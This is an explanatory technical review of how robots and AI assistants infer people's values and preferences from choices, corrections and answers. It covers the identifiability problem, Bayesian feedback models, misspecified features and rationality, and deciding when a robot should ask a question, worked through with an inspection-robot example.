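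Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that no amount of observation can separate a person's values from their mistakes without further assumptions. They describe a person as a reward function, which represents the person's values, combined with a *planner*, which turns those values into actions and includes all the person's biases. Observers see only the actions, and any reward function is compatible with them, because there is always a planner that produces those actions whatever the reward function is.

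An operator who always chooses the short corridor could value saving time and be good at it. They could also hate saving time and be perfectly bad at getting what they want, or want nothing and be following a habit. Watching them in more buildings doesn't help, because the ambiguity Armstrong and Mindermann describe remains even if the observer knows what the person would do in every possible situation.

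A program that prefers simpler explanations would not necessarily reject the second and third, even though they seem silly. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and both have short programs. The habit explanation needs only a description of the behaviour and a reward function of zero. The explanation in which the operator hates saving time needs just two more minus signs than the one in which the operator values it, one on the reward function and one on the planner.

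They also argue that the explanation people would find reasonable is more complicated than the silly ones, because it has to include much about human error. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much those people would pay for goods. A full explanation would have to specify how strong this effect is, and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

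This last step is the weakest, and Armstrong and Mindermann present it as a conjecture. A long explanation can still be the shortest one that generates complicated behaviour. If people's brains contain something like goals, then describing the goals and the errors might take less space than listing everything a person would do. Physicists could similarly put the whole history of the universe into its starting conditions and have laws that do nothing, but few would give up looking for simple laws because of that.

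The minus signs are harder to dismiss because a robot that is supposed to help has to pursue the operator's values without repeating their mistakes. If it gets the sign of those values wrong, it will work against the operator even while predicting every choice correctly. A robot that only had to predict the operator's next choice wouldn't need to separate values from mistakes, just as a physicist can predict what happens even with an odd split between laws and starting conditions.

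Some assumption about people therefore has to come from outside the recordings, but it may be modest. Assuming that people usually do better than chance at getting what they want is enough to rule out the operator who always acts against their own goals. Armstrong and Mindermann don't object to this. They point out that people judge each other's motives every day and often agree, so people must share assumptions that make this possible.

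Shah and colleagues tested how well rewards can be inferred from behaviour under modest assumptions. They simulated people moving around a grid with a few rewarding or harmful squares. Some planned perfectly, while others were short-sighted, overconfident or easily tempted by a nearby reward, and half of them also chose somewhat at random. A neural network learned both how the people planned and what the rewards were. Shah and colleagues then measured the percentage of the maximum reward that a perfect planner would earn using the inferred rewards.

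The network averaged 86.4 per cent when it started from the assumption that people plan nearly perfectly and then adjusted to their behaviour, but only 2.6 per cent without that starting assumption. It averaged 89.5 per cent when it was given what people wanted in most of the tasks, so that it could learn their mistakes first. Fixed assumptions did worse than either of these successful approaches, with 67.0 per cent for perfect planning and 79.7 per cent for Boltzmann-rational choice.

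The 2.6 per cent figure suggests that a program won't reach a sensible explanation from data alone. It doesn't directly measure the impossibility result, because a network that starts from random settings may fail for other reasons. The successful runs had 8,000 demonstrations from simulated people who made the same kind of mistake in every task, which real operators probably don't do.

Other results support the modest reply. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) reports that, under various simulated biases, small errors in the assumed model of a person didn't cause large errors in the inferred rewards. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers people who are still learning a task. If an observer assumes only that they will eventually do about as well as possible, it can generally infer nothing about their values beyond which action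 they prefer in each situation. With the stronger Boltzmann-rational assumption, it can limit the error in the inferred rewards.

People who act on false beliefs can seem to want something they don't. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018), Reddy, Dragan and Levine studied people who act sensibly on a wrong idea of how their controls work. Standard IRL inferred the wrong rewards from their behaviour, but it could infer accurate ones after the researchers had estimated what they believed. Beliefs can also be inferred from behaviour when the person's goal is known. Rawat and Rust mention a study in which researchers inferred professional tennis players' beliefs about where to serve, because they could safely assume that the players wanted to win.

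Irrational behaviour can even reveal more about a person's preferences than rational behaviour does. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example in which two rewards lie near a hole. A rational person stays away from the hole whichever reward they prefer, so their behaviour doesn't reveal their preference. An over-optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the reward they like better. An observer can infer the preference from this only if they already know that the person is over-optimistic.

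### An operator who always uses the short corridor

Suppose a log shows fifty inspections of similar buildings, and the operator sent the robot down the short corridor every time. Perhaps they value time and have a *w* above 0.6. Or perhaps they would rather have the extra samples, but they may fear that the long corridor will collapse on the robot, or may not know that it exists because it isn't on their map.

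All three explanations predict the short corridor on every inspection. A program that starts by giving each a probability of one third will still do so after fifty inspections, or after five thousand. A program that considers only time and samples will do worse, because it will report a high *w* whichever explanation is true. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, which concerns how people travel, warns that when a model leaves out part of the situation, the learned reward can absorb the effects of people's beliefs and constraints.

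The right observations can distinguish the three. The table assumes that the operators in the last two rows would choose the long corridor if they knew about it and thought it was safe.

| Why the operator uses the short corridor | If rubble blocks the short corridor | If the operator sees the long corridor on a map | If an engineer also confirms that it is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values time | sends the robot down the long one | still chooses the short one | still chooses the short one |
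| Fears the long corridor | calls the robot back | still chooses the short one | switches to the long one |
| Doesn't know it exists | calls the robot back | switches to the long one | stays with the long one |

Waiting for rubble to block the short corridor would identify the operator who values time, but it wouldn't distinguish the other two. Showing the operator a complete map and then the engineer's finding would distinguish all three. It would be even quicker to ask, "If both corridors were safe, would you give up twenty minutes for three more samples?" A yes means that *w* is below 0.6. The robot can then ask whether the operator knew about the long corridor and what worried them about it.

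Fear can be a mixture of beliefs and values. One operator may think a collapse is likely, while another thinks it is unlikely but would hate to lose the robot. Asking each operator how likely a collapse is would help to tell them apart. The second operator's reward function also needs a third feature, the robot's survival.

These tests still depend on assumptions about people. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player, Alice, who has a strong hand and matches a confident bet from Bob. She may want his money and believe, from her cards, that she will win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and believe, from his confidence, that his hand is better. They accept that an observer could find out which is true by watching her when she knows Bob's cards, but that observer would already be assuming a lot about how people behave. In the corridor case, the robot has to assume that the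 operator reads the map, believes the engineer and answers honestly. These assumptions seem reasonable about someone who wants the inspection to succeed.

### When the average is wrong for the individual

Even a perfect estimate of what other people want may not apply to the operator. Suppose half of all operators have a *w* of 0.2 and half have a *w* of 0.8, so the average is 0.5. Suppose also that a middle route to the building saves twelve minutes and yields three samples. At a *w* of 0.5, this route scores 2.1, compared with 2.0 for the long route and 1.5 for the short one. A robot that relies on the average will therefore take the middle route, which is no operator's first choice, because those with a *w* of 0.2 want the long route and those with a *w* of 0.8 want the short one.

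The middle route is a reasonable choice for a robot that can't ask its operator. Its average score across the two groups is 2.1, compared with 2.0 for always taking the long route and 1.5 for always taking the short one. But a robot that could identify its operator's group would average 2.5. Recording another million operators would make the average more precise but wouldn't narrow that gap.

Real preferences differ in this way too. In *Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features* (2025), 12 people described how a household robot's distance from people and from a stove should depend on the situation. For distance from people, six gave the same general preference, two shared a different one, and four each had their own. For the stove, seven agreed and five had individual preferences. When the stove was off, one user didn't mind where the robot went, while another still wanted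 it to avoid the space directly above the stove. A robot that followed the most common preference would have gone against what about half of these people asked for.

Twelve people is a small sample, and a single reviewer sorted their short written answers. The reviewer also grouped vague answers together, so some people who seemed to agree may have differed on the details.

Larger differences between people don't always have a large effect on how satisfied they are. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) compared personalised responses from a software assistant with generic ones. Participants preferred the personalised response in 62 per cent of comparisons, more than the 50 per cent expected by chance, but the generic response was evidently often good enough. According to the study, learning from a population can identify the dimensions on which people differ, such as timing and how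 much the assistant should do on its own, but can't fully determine what each user wants on those dimensions.

Recordings of other operators could supply a similar list of features for the inspection robot. If many of those operators avoided unstable ceilings, engineers would know to include the robot's survival in the reward function before anyone asked about it. Recordings also show which priorities are common and which are rare. *Coloring Between the Lines* (2025) gives the example of a robot that helps people eat. General knowledge is enough to rule out peanut butter on French fries, but not to tell whether a particular person wants ketchup or barbecue sauce. The robot's choices matched users' wishes better as it learned from each meal.

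Recordings can also supply a starting guess, as the earlier interviews did for the prenatal program. Newman (2024) tried this in *Assistive value alignment using in-situ naturalistic human behaviors* for household jobs such as organising a cupboard. A large model learned from many users and set the starting weights for a much simpler model, which adjusted them whenever the current user corrected where the robot had put something. At first, the combination performed as well as the large model, and it adapted as quickly as the simple one. In the longer tasks, the simple model alone still hadn't caught up after twenty rounds.

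## How an answer becomes an estimate of someone's values

An operator can pick one of two routes, refuse a plan, push a robot's arm aside or shout "stay away from that wall". A program that learns value weights has to turn each of these into numbers. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that a single scheme covers many of the kinds of feedback researchers had tried by then. The scheme treats every piece of feedback as a choice from a set of options and assumes that people choose better options more often.

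### Feedback as a choice

To use the scheme, an engineer has to specify which options the person was choosing from and what robot behaviour each option implies. The engineer has to translate options into behaviour because a reward function can score a route but not a sentence or a push.

In a comparison, the options are the two routes on the screen. With an off switch, the options are stopping the robot and letting it continue along its route. An operator who presses the switch has chosen to stop it, which is evidence that whatever the robot was about to do had a low reward. The scheme also covers traces that people didn't intend as feedback. If a carpet lies across the shortest way to a goal and has no footprints on it, people have probably been walking around it, and the robot should probably do the same.

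The program then applies the same Boltzmann-rational formula as inverse reinforcement learning, but first multiplies every reward by β (beta), a parameter for how reliably the person picks the better option. A person with a β of zero chooses at random, and one with a very high β almost always picks the best option. Jeon and colleagues derive the formula by supposing that the person settles for something good enough. Of all the patterns of choice that fall short of the best reward by a given average amount, the formula describes the one that assumes the least about the person. β is smaller when the shortfall is larger.

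With only two options, the formula reduces to an S-shaped curve called a sigmoid:

probability of choosing A over B = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−β × (reward of A − reward of B)))

The probability depends only on the difference between the rewards. When that difference is zero, the probability is one half, so under this model people make most of their mistakes when the rewards are close.

After each answer, the program updates its estimate with Bayes' rule:

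new probability of a hypothesis = old probability × probability of the answer under that hypothesis ÷ overall probability of the answer

The overall probability is the same product, added up over all the hypotheses.

### Three answers from the operator

Suppose the inspection robot considers just two hypotheses. Either the operator mostly values time, with a *w* of 0.8, or mostly values samples, with a *w* of 0.2. The robot first gives each hypothesis a probability of 0.5. It then proposes a plan change that would save ten minutes but give up one sample.

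The change is worth *w* − (1 − *w*), which is 0.6 to an operator who values time and −0.6 to one who values samples. With a β of 2, the operator who values time accepts with probability 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−1.2)), or 0.77. The operator who values samples accepts with probability 0.23. If the operator accepts, the new probability that they value time is

0.5 × 0.77 ÷ (0.5 × 0.77 + 0.5 × 0.23) = 0.77

Each acceptance multiplies the odds by 0.77 ÷ 0.23, or about 3.3. A second acceptance of a similar proposal raises the probability to 0.92, and a third raises it to 0.97. A refusal divides the odds by the same factor, so one acceptance and one refusal return the probability to its starting value.

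A real program handles many possible values of *w*, and usually several weights at once. Computing exact sums then often takes too long, so programs use a random sample of possible weights or keep only the best estimate.

The arithmetic also depends on knowing which options the person was choosing between. The robot assumed that a refusal meant "keep the current plan", but the operator may have refused in the hope of a better proposal. Jeon and colleagues warn that a program can get these unstated options wrong and therefore infer worse rewards. *Introduction to choice set misspecification in reward* describes the problem as a mismatch between the choices a person could have considered and the choices the robot assumes they considered. For example, the operator never chose the long corridor because it wasn't on the map.

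### What each kind of feedback tells the robot

| Feedback | What the robot can learn | Cost to the person | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | which of two results is better | watching both | people overlook details and get tired |
| Accept or reject | whether a plan beats the alternative | one judgement per plan | the person has another alternative in mind |
| Rating | roughly how good a result is | one judgement on a scale | people use the same scale differently |
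| Physical correction | which way to change the behaviour | effort, and being within reach | one push changes several features |
| Verbal description | which feature matters, sometimes why | a sentence or two | words are vague about amounts |

Ratings look more informative than comparisons, but people find it much harder to give them consistently. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) found this in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, where they trained simulated robots and game-playing programs from people's judgements of short video clips. Comparisons also worked much better than ratings for training the simulated robots, although neither method was reliably better in Atari games. Jeon and colleagues point to a related problem with praise and punishment, which people give according to how well the robot did relative to their expectations. An operator who expected a bad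 route may therefore praise a mediocre one.

Comparisons can still take a long time. In *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026) asked ten adults with paralysis how a kitchen robot should move around them. The participants watched videos and gave their preferences in three ways. A questionnaire with fixed levels took 4 minutes 10 seconds on average, and spoken or typed comments took 6 minutes 16 seconds. In the 30 minutes allowed for comparisons, people finished only about 41 of 153, at around 44 seconds each. However, the comparison method was designed to cover every possible pair, and a program that chose its questions well would need fewer. Because the participants never finished the comparisons, Shankar and colleagues also couldn't test whether a full set would have led to better robot behaviour.

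For people without such impairments, comparing is physically easier than demonstrating. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), people chose between simulated movements of a robot arm. They rated the physical demand at 3.8 on a standard workload scale, while a separate group who had guided an arm by hand rated it at 31.7. The difference in overall workload, 17.4 against 24.2, was not statistically significant.

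### Learning from a push

Engineers have traditionally programmed robot arms to treat a push as a disturbance, so the arm gives way and then returns to its original path when the person lets go. *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (Bajcsy, O'Malley and colleagues, 2017) compared such an arm with one that learned from the push. Ten people corrected an arm that had the wrong priorities when carrying a cup. It tilted the cup in one task, lifted it too high above the table in another, and carried it over a laptop in a third.

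When someone pushed the learning arm, a program bent the planned path smoothly in the direction of the push and treated the result as the path the person wanted. It then updated the weights:

new weights = old weights + α × (features of the bent path − features of the planned path)

Here α sets the size of the step. If the bent path kept the cup closer to the table, the weight on staying close to the table went up. The arm immediately planned the rest of its movement with the new weights.

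In all three tasks, people used less force and spent less time pushing when the arm learned, and the arm came closer to the intended movement. People rated the learning arm 5.1 out of 7 for understanding what they wanted, and the other arm 1.7, but they didn't find the learning arm easier to predict. All ten participants had technical backgrounds, and the program considered only speed and the one feature that was wrong in each task, so there was little doubt about the purpose of a push.

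The purpose of a correction is less clear when there are more features. *QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a driver who steers a semi-autonomous car away from a traffic cone. If this takes the car toward a puddle, a program that uses only the steering may infer that the driver likes puddles. If the driver also says "Stay far from the cones!", a language model can identify the cones as the relevant feature. Words can be ambiguous too, since "Stay away!" doesn't specify from what or by how much.

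In a simulated road with a cone and a puddle, adding words to corrections cut the error in the learned weights from 0.59 to 0.08. In a study with 15 people at a steering wheel, combining steering with words also did better than either one alone, though the language model still had information about the steering in the words-only version. Participants preferred the combination but didn't find it significantly easier to use.

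People may also push too hard or too gently, so Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback*, use only the direction of a correction, not its strength. Their method learns a safety limit, such as how far a robot may tilt a container, from tens of corrections. Someone may also use several pushes to fix a single mistake, for example by lifting a robot's arm and then turning it. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) argues that treating each push as a separate event, as a simple Bayesian update does, misses crucial information.

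### How many answers it takes

Christiano and colleagues showed in 2017 that a modest amount of human feedback could train fairly complex behaviour. People compared clips one to two seconds long and usually answered within three to five seconds. With 700 answers per task, simulated robots nearly matched those trained on the true reward function. Atari games took 5,500 answers, and the results were more mixed. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 answers, given in less than an hour.

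People had to keep answering while the policy was training. When all the answers came at the start, a program playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to extremely long rallies. The early answers didn't cover the situations a better player would reach, much like the early laps in Ross and colleagues' racing game.

Recent papers report very different numbers of answers. *Masked IRL* (2025) notes that learning one reward function from comparisons often takes thousands of queries. *CLARIFY* (2025) used 20 to 100 answers per training run on robot tasks, although the researchers answered the questions themselves. *CRED* (2026) used six comparisons per task in a study of navigation and tabletop work. Merker and colleagues used ten per task for a robot carrying a cup of coffee.

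These numbers differ so much mainly because the programs started with different amounts of knowledge. A yes-or-no answer gives at most one *bit* of information, enough to decide between two equally likely possibilities. Ten perfect answers can therefore distinguish at most 2^10, or 1,024, possibilities. If *w* is the only unknown and each answer halves the remaining range, ten answers narrow it to about a thousandth of the original range. Merker and colleagues' robot had four relevant features: the angle of the cup and its distances from the table, the laptop and the person. Only the proportions between the four weights affect which movement is best, so three numbers were unknown. Ten answers can distinguish at most about ten levels of each.

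Real answers carry less information than the maximum possible. In the inspection robot example, the operator gives the less likely answer 23 per cent of the time, so the first answer carries about 0.22 bits on average. A rating on a five-point scale could carry up to 2.3 bits, but inconsistent use of the scale reduces that amount.

Christiano and colleagues' program used a neural network to predict rewards directly from the robot's measurements or the game's images. It had no list of features, so it also had to learn which aspects of this data mattered. Even 700 perfect answers could supply at most 700 bits of information for this. The simulated robot tasks were manageable partly because their true reward functions were quite simple formulas of distances, positions and velocities.

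The low counts from 2026 therefore depend on someone supplying the right features. Merker and colleagues' program also started from demonstrations that covered most of the task well. The researchers had told their participants what the robot was supposed to do, so the participants weren't expressing their own values. Bajcsy and colleagues and Abi Nader and colleagues did the same so they could check the learned weights against a known answer. A person who first has to work out what they want would probably need to answer more questions.

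### When the robot lacks a feature

Suppose the operator does value time, but refuses the robot's time-saving proposals because each quicker route runs under a cracked ceiling. The robot measures only time and samples, so it attributes the refusals to a strong preference for samples. After three refusals, it assigns a probability of 0.97 to *w* = 0.2, and further refusals make it more certain of the wrong weights.

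*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018) proposes that a robot should learn less from a correction that its features don't explain. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) does this by estimating β separately for each correction. If no weighting of the known features makes a push look sensible, the estimated β is low and the program barely changes the weights. In its experiment, people deliberately corrected one feature, such as the cup's distance from the table. The estimated β was high when the robot's list of features included that feature and low when it didn't. With a fixed β, the program changed the weights of features that people hadn't meant to correct.

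This limits the damage, but the robot still has no information about the ceiling, as the 2018 paper acknowledges. A low β is also ambiguous. An operator who accepts five proposals and refuses five that offer the same trade may be answering carelessly, or all five refusals may involve cracked ceilings.

An answer that looks like a mistake may be a better guide to what people want than the official reward function. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) describes comparisons in which most volunteers preferred the clip that the reward function scored lower, because a high-scoring movement can look clumsy or indirect. A program that treated the scores as correct would count these answers as errors.

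To fix the problem properly, the robot needs a new feature, and words are probably the quickest way to identify it. "Not under that ceiling" conveys something that no number of yes-or-no answers about time and samples could. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) uses spoken or written corrections, together with demonstrations, to revise the list of features. Earlier methods of this kind alternate between revising the list and estimating the weights.

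If a robot adds a feature after every surprise, its list of features keeps growing and it may start to learn from coincidences. *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that the robot may already have the right feature but have learned it badly, so that it fails in new surroundings. The paper proposes checking whether the feature is missing or badly learned and, if it is badly learned, training it on more varied data.

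Xie and colleagues' method can prove that no setting of its current features fits the person's corrections, but it doesn't identify what is missing. They suggest that engineers start with a few features and add more until the user is satisfied.

Sometimes all the features are on the list, but the reward function combines them wrongly. Shankar and colleagues describe a user who prefers a fast robot to a slow one and a silent robot to a talkative one, but strongly dislikes one that is both fast and silent because it might startle them. No weighted sum can represent this, so the function needs an extra term for the combination, as in Keeney's work.

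### When people answer less reliably than the robot assumes

A robot that assumes too high a β gives too much weight to mistaken answers. Suppose the operator's true β is 2, but the robot assumes 10. A single answer to the ten-minute proposal then moves the probability from 0.5 to 0.998. The operator gives the less likely answer 23 per cent of the time, and when that happens on the first question, the robot becomes almost certain of the wrong weights. If the robot assumes a β of 0.5 instead, it needs twelve acceptances to reach 0.97, rather than three. Assuming too low a β wastes the operator's time but is much less likely to mislead the robot.

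*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) found the same asymmetry in experiments and in theory. Overestimating β was particularly harmful, and estimating it from the person's feedback helped avoid this.

Even with the right β, the sigmoid handles careless slips badly, because it assigns a probability near zero to a mistake on an easy question. Say the operator has accepted three proposals, and the robot now offers to save an hour for one sample. Under the sigmoid, an operator who values time would refuse about once in 10,000 such offers. If the operator refuses by accident, by pressing the wrong button for example, the robot's estimate of the probability that they value time drops from 0.97 to 0.01.

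Christiano and colleagues dealt with this problem by assuming that people answer at random 10 per cent of the time, however easy the question. With that allowance for all four answers, the probability drops only from 0.96 to 0.78. However, the allowance also makes learning from good answers slightly slower.

People can also be reliable about one feature and careless about another. Someone teaching a robot to carry a knife may always keep it well away from the stove but pay less attention to how close it comes to people. An earlier paper by Merker, Walker and Bobu, *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), detects this from demonstrations, because features the teacher attends to vary much less between demonstrations than neglected ones.

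In their later study, Merker and colleagues gave each feature its own β and had the robot tell people which feature to concentrate on. With twelve participants, this improved the learned rewards and made the questions easier to answer. But in simulations with one neglected feature, the results peaked after a few questions and then declined, because answers about that feature alone don't show how to balance it against the others. One participant was likewise unsure how much priority to give the feature.

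Presenting the options more clearly can prevent some mistakes. Lyu, Das and colleagues (2024), in *FARPLS*, watched twelve people compare videos of a robot picking up cans and found that they overlooked less obvious details and struggled to stay focused. They then built an interface that highlights unusual features and marks the important moments in each video. In a test with 42 people who each compared 105 pairs, those who used the new interface answered more consistently than those who used an ordinary one. They also took significantly longer, so the extra time per question may offset some of the time saved by asking fewer questions.

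### When priorities change

The inspection robot's use of Bayes' rule assumes that every answer comes from the same *w*. But people's criteria can shift while they are answering. One of the twelve people in Lyu and colleagues' first study first thought that the robot must not knock a can over, because it probably couldn't pick the can up afterwards. He changed his priorities after seeing it pick one up. His underlying values may have stayed the same while his beliefs about the robot changed, but a program that learned from his earlier answers would be out of date either way.

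The operator outside the building could change priorities more abruptly, for example after an aftershock. If they have already accepted 30 time-saving proposals and now want samples instead, they would have to refuse 30 similar proposals just to return the robot's estimate to even odds between the two priorities.

The available remedies solve only part of the problem. Abi Nader and colleagues assume that a person's preferences stay constant within one episode of interaction. Xie and colleagues let the person's idea of what is safe change from moment to moment, as long as it stays within a fixed range, and the robot aims for any setting inside that range. This approach would handle an operator whose *w* drifts between 0.7 and 0.8, but probably not one whose *w* suddenly drops to 0.2.

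A simpler option is to give older answers less weight. If each earlier answer loses a fifth of its remaining weight whenever a new one arrives, four refusals in a row are enough to outweigh any number of earlier acceptances. But a few mistakes in a row will also move the estimate more, since the robot can't distinguish them from a change of mind. The robot could ask whether something has changed, or the operator could tell it that samples now matter more, which is quicker than refusing four proposals.

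## Choosing what to ask and when

Ten answers can narrow *w* to a thousandth of its range only if each question halves the remaining possibilities, and a randomly chosen question usually doesn't. In *active querying*, a program compares many possible questions and has the robot ask the one whose answer should be most useful. An answer can be useful because it makes the robot's estimate of the person's weights more precise or because it leads to a better decision, and the best question for one purpose is often not the best for the other.

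### How much an answer should reveal

One standard score is *expected information gain*, which measures the robot's uncertainty by its entropy, in bits. If the robot gives one hypothesis the probability p and the only other one 1 − p, then

entropy = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

This is 1 bit when the hypotheses are equally likely and zero when the robot is certain. The score of a question is

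expected information gain = entropy now − average entropy after the answer

In the inspection robot example, β is 2 and the odds are even between an operator who values time (*w* = 0.8) and one who values samples (*w* = 0.2). As before, either answer to the robot's offer to save ten minutes at the cost of one sample moves the probabilities to 0.77 and 0.23. This lowers the entropy from 1 bit to 0.78 bits, a gain of about 0.22 bits. An offer to save thirty minutes at the cost of three samples moves the probabilities to 0.97 and 0.03, a gain of about 0.82 bits. The exchange rate is the same, but more is at stake, so the operator is less likely to give the wrong answer.

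An operator's answer to a proposal that saves ten minutes and brings back an extra sample doesn't help to tell the two kinds of operator apart, because both would accept it 88 per cent of the time.

With only two hypotheses, raising the stakes is enough. If *w* could be anything between 0 and 1, the exchange rate would matter too. Trading one sample for ten minutes only separates weights above 0.5 from weights below it, so the next question would need a different rate to narrow *w* further.

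### Volume removal and options that look the same

*Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) introduced an earlier score, *volume removal*, to robotics. Its program composed pairs of simulated car movements to show to a person, instead of picking questions from a fixed list. In simulation, it found the right reward function faster than methods that didn't choose their questions or couldn't compose new ones.

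The "volume" is the total probability of all the hypotheses. When a program applies Bayes' rule to an answer, this total drops below 1 until the last step rescales it. The shortfall is the volume removed. For a question with two possible answers, its expected size is

expected volume removed = 1 − (probability of first answer)² − (probability of second answer)²

The share of probability that an answer is expected to remove from the robot's hypotheses is largest, at 0.5, whenever the robot thinks both answers are equally likely. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) proved in *Asking Easy Questions* that a question with two identical options also gets this highest score. The person can only guess, so every hypothesis loses half its probability and their relative probabilities stay the same.

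| Proposal | Information gain, bits | Expected volume removed |
|---|---|---|
| Save ten minutes, lose one sample | 0.22 | 0.5 |
| Save thirty minutes, lose three samples | 0.82 | 0.5 |
| Swap the current route for an identical one | 0 | 0.5 |
| Save ten minutes, gain one sample | 0 | 0.21 |

Volume removal can't distinguish the best question in the table from a pointless one. Bıyık and colleagues suggest that it works in practice only because the search for the best question tends to settle on a more informative one. Even then, the options can be too similar for the user to tell apart. In their example, a household robot that could reach for a plate at 0 to 10 metres per second asks whether the user would prefer 4.9 or 5.1.

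Information gain avoids this because it can also be written as a difference between two kinds of uncertainty:

expected information gain = robot's uncertainty about the answer − person's own uncertainty about the answer

The second term is the average entropy of the answer if the person's weights were known. It is high when the options seem equally good to the person, so the score favours questions that the person can answer easily but whose answers the robot can't predict. This relies on the β model being roughly right about which questions people find easy.

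Bıyık and colleagues compared the scores in four simulated tasks, including driving and tossing an object into a basket, and information gain led to faster learning in all four. They then asked 15 people about two of the simulations and 12 about a real robot arm. Each person answered 30 questions per task, half chosen by each method and mixed at random. People found the information-gain questions easier in all three tasks. In the two simulations, they also saw fewer pairs they couldn't tell apart and preferred the behaviour the robot learned from information gain.

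The results appear as learning curves, without a figure for how many questions the better score saves. A later paper, *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020), gives such figures for a different improvement, which is to show the robot one demonstration before it asks anything. In simulation, a robot given the demonstration learned as much from ten questions as a robot without it learned from 30 for driving, 35 for landing a spacecraft and 20 for moving an arm. Volume removal chose the questions in both cases, so the saving came from the demonstration. More demonstrations didn't always help. Three were worse than one for the arm, where good demonstrations are hard to give.

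Choosing a question also takes time. In a study with a real robot arm, Bıyık and colleagues found that people preferred one demonstration and 15 questions to five demonstrations and no questions, but didn't rate the combination as easier. Several complained about the wait, because the program took about 45 seconds to generate each question.

### Whether the answer would change anything

Even a well-chosen question may not be worth asking. The method in Bıyık and colleagues' 2019 paper subtracts a penalty from each question's information gain and stops when no question scores above zero. But someone has to decide how many bits of information a minute of the operator's time is worth, and there is no obvious way to do that.

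The *value of information* avoids the problem by measuring an answer in units of reward. Decision analysts, Raiffa among them, worked out the idea in the 1960s. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply it to software assistants with a formula that amounts to this:

value of a question = average reward of the best action after the answer − reward of the best action now

The robot should ask if the value is greater than the cost of the interruption.

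Suppose the inspection robot must choose between the short route, which scores 1 + *w*, and the long one, which scores 4(1 − *w*). If the two kinds of operator are equally likely, the short route averages 1.5 and the long one 2.0, so the robot would take the long one if it didn't ask. If it first makes the ten-minute proposal, it will take the short route if the operator accepts and the long one if the operator refuses. This raises the average reward to 2.15, so the question is worth 0.15, while the thirty-minute proposal is worth 0.46.

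Each minute that the robot spends waiting costs a tenth of a unit of time saved, or 0.05 in reward on average. It should therefore ask the ten-minute question if the answer takes less than about three minutes, and the thirty-minute one if it takes less than about nine. (This counts only the robot's delay. The operator's attention would lower both limits.)

After the operator accepts two ten-minute proposals, the probability that they value time is 0.92. The short route is better whenever that probability is above two thirds. A third ten-minute proposal would teach the robot a little about *w*, but it has no value because even a refusal would only lower the probability to 0.77. The thirty-minute proposal could still change the decision, because a refusal would lower the probability to 0.23.

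This calculation looks only one question ahead, so a robot that uses it can stop asking too early. Two refusals in a row would lower the probability to 0.5 and change the route, even though one wouldn't. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) adds that a question with no informational value may still be polite. An operator might reasonably want the robot to check before it gives up samples, however sure it is.

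Dong and colleagues tested the rule on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping. It matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 combinations of task and penalty for asking. One task mixed animal guessing with diagnosis, and a correct diagnosis earned ten times as much as a correct animal guess. The rule scored 14.14 on this task, while the best rule that asked questions until the model's reported confidence was high enough scored 11.49. The method should do well on this kind of task because a confidence rule doesn't account for the difference in stakes.

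Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) found a similar result for household planning in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*. Their method satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of users' preferences, compared with 44 per cent for a model trained to ask clarifying questions, and it asked roughly a fifth as many questions. It also did about six points better than an assistant that always asked. However, a language model played the users, so the experiment did not test whether people would tire of answering.

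They also considered users who can correct the assistant after it acts. If corrections are easy, asking first often has no advantage over acting and being corrected. This is probably true when a robot puts a cup on the wrong shelf. The inspection robot can't undo a trip down the wrong stairwell, so it has more reason to ask first.

Interruptions are more annoying when they come close together. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) describes a robot that sets a high penalty for interrupting just after it has asked a question, then lowers the penalty steadily. It asks again once its uncertainty about the person's goal exceeds the penalty.

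### Asking when confidence is low

A simpler approach is to ask whenever the robot's confidence falls below a threshold. If the penalties for each action and question are known, the value of information determines the threshold. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (Pathak and Krishna, 2026) applies this to a robot arm that has failed at a task and must work out why. The right repair carries a penalty of 1, choosing a wrong one first adds 10, and a question carries a penalty of 3. The person's answer is correct 80 per cent of the time, unhelpful 15 per cent and wrong 5 per cent.

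A robot whose diagnosis is right 40 per cent of the time can expect a penalty of 7.0 if it acts and 5.4 if it asks. At 80 per cent, the expected penalties are 3.0 and 4.8. The robot should ask if its diagnosis is less than about 59 per cent likely to be right. That threshold rises to 82 per cent if the penalty for asking a question is only 1. If the penalty is 10, the robot should never ask.

The six models that Pathak and Krishna tested, all able to read images and text, didn't behave like this. One asked every time, however large the penalty for asking, and another asked in only 19 to 29 per cent of cases even when the penalty was small. Their stated confidence was not a useful guide either. On failed grasps, one model always gave 50 out of 100 and another always gave 100, even when its answer was that nobody could determine the cause. These were fairly small open models, and stronger ones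 may do better. But an engineer who uses a model's stated confidence to decide when it should ask should at least check how reliable that confidence is.

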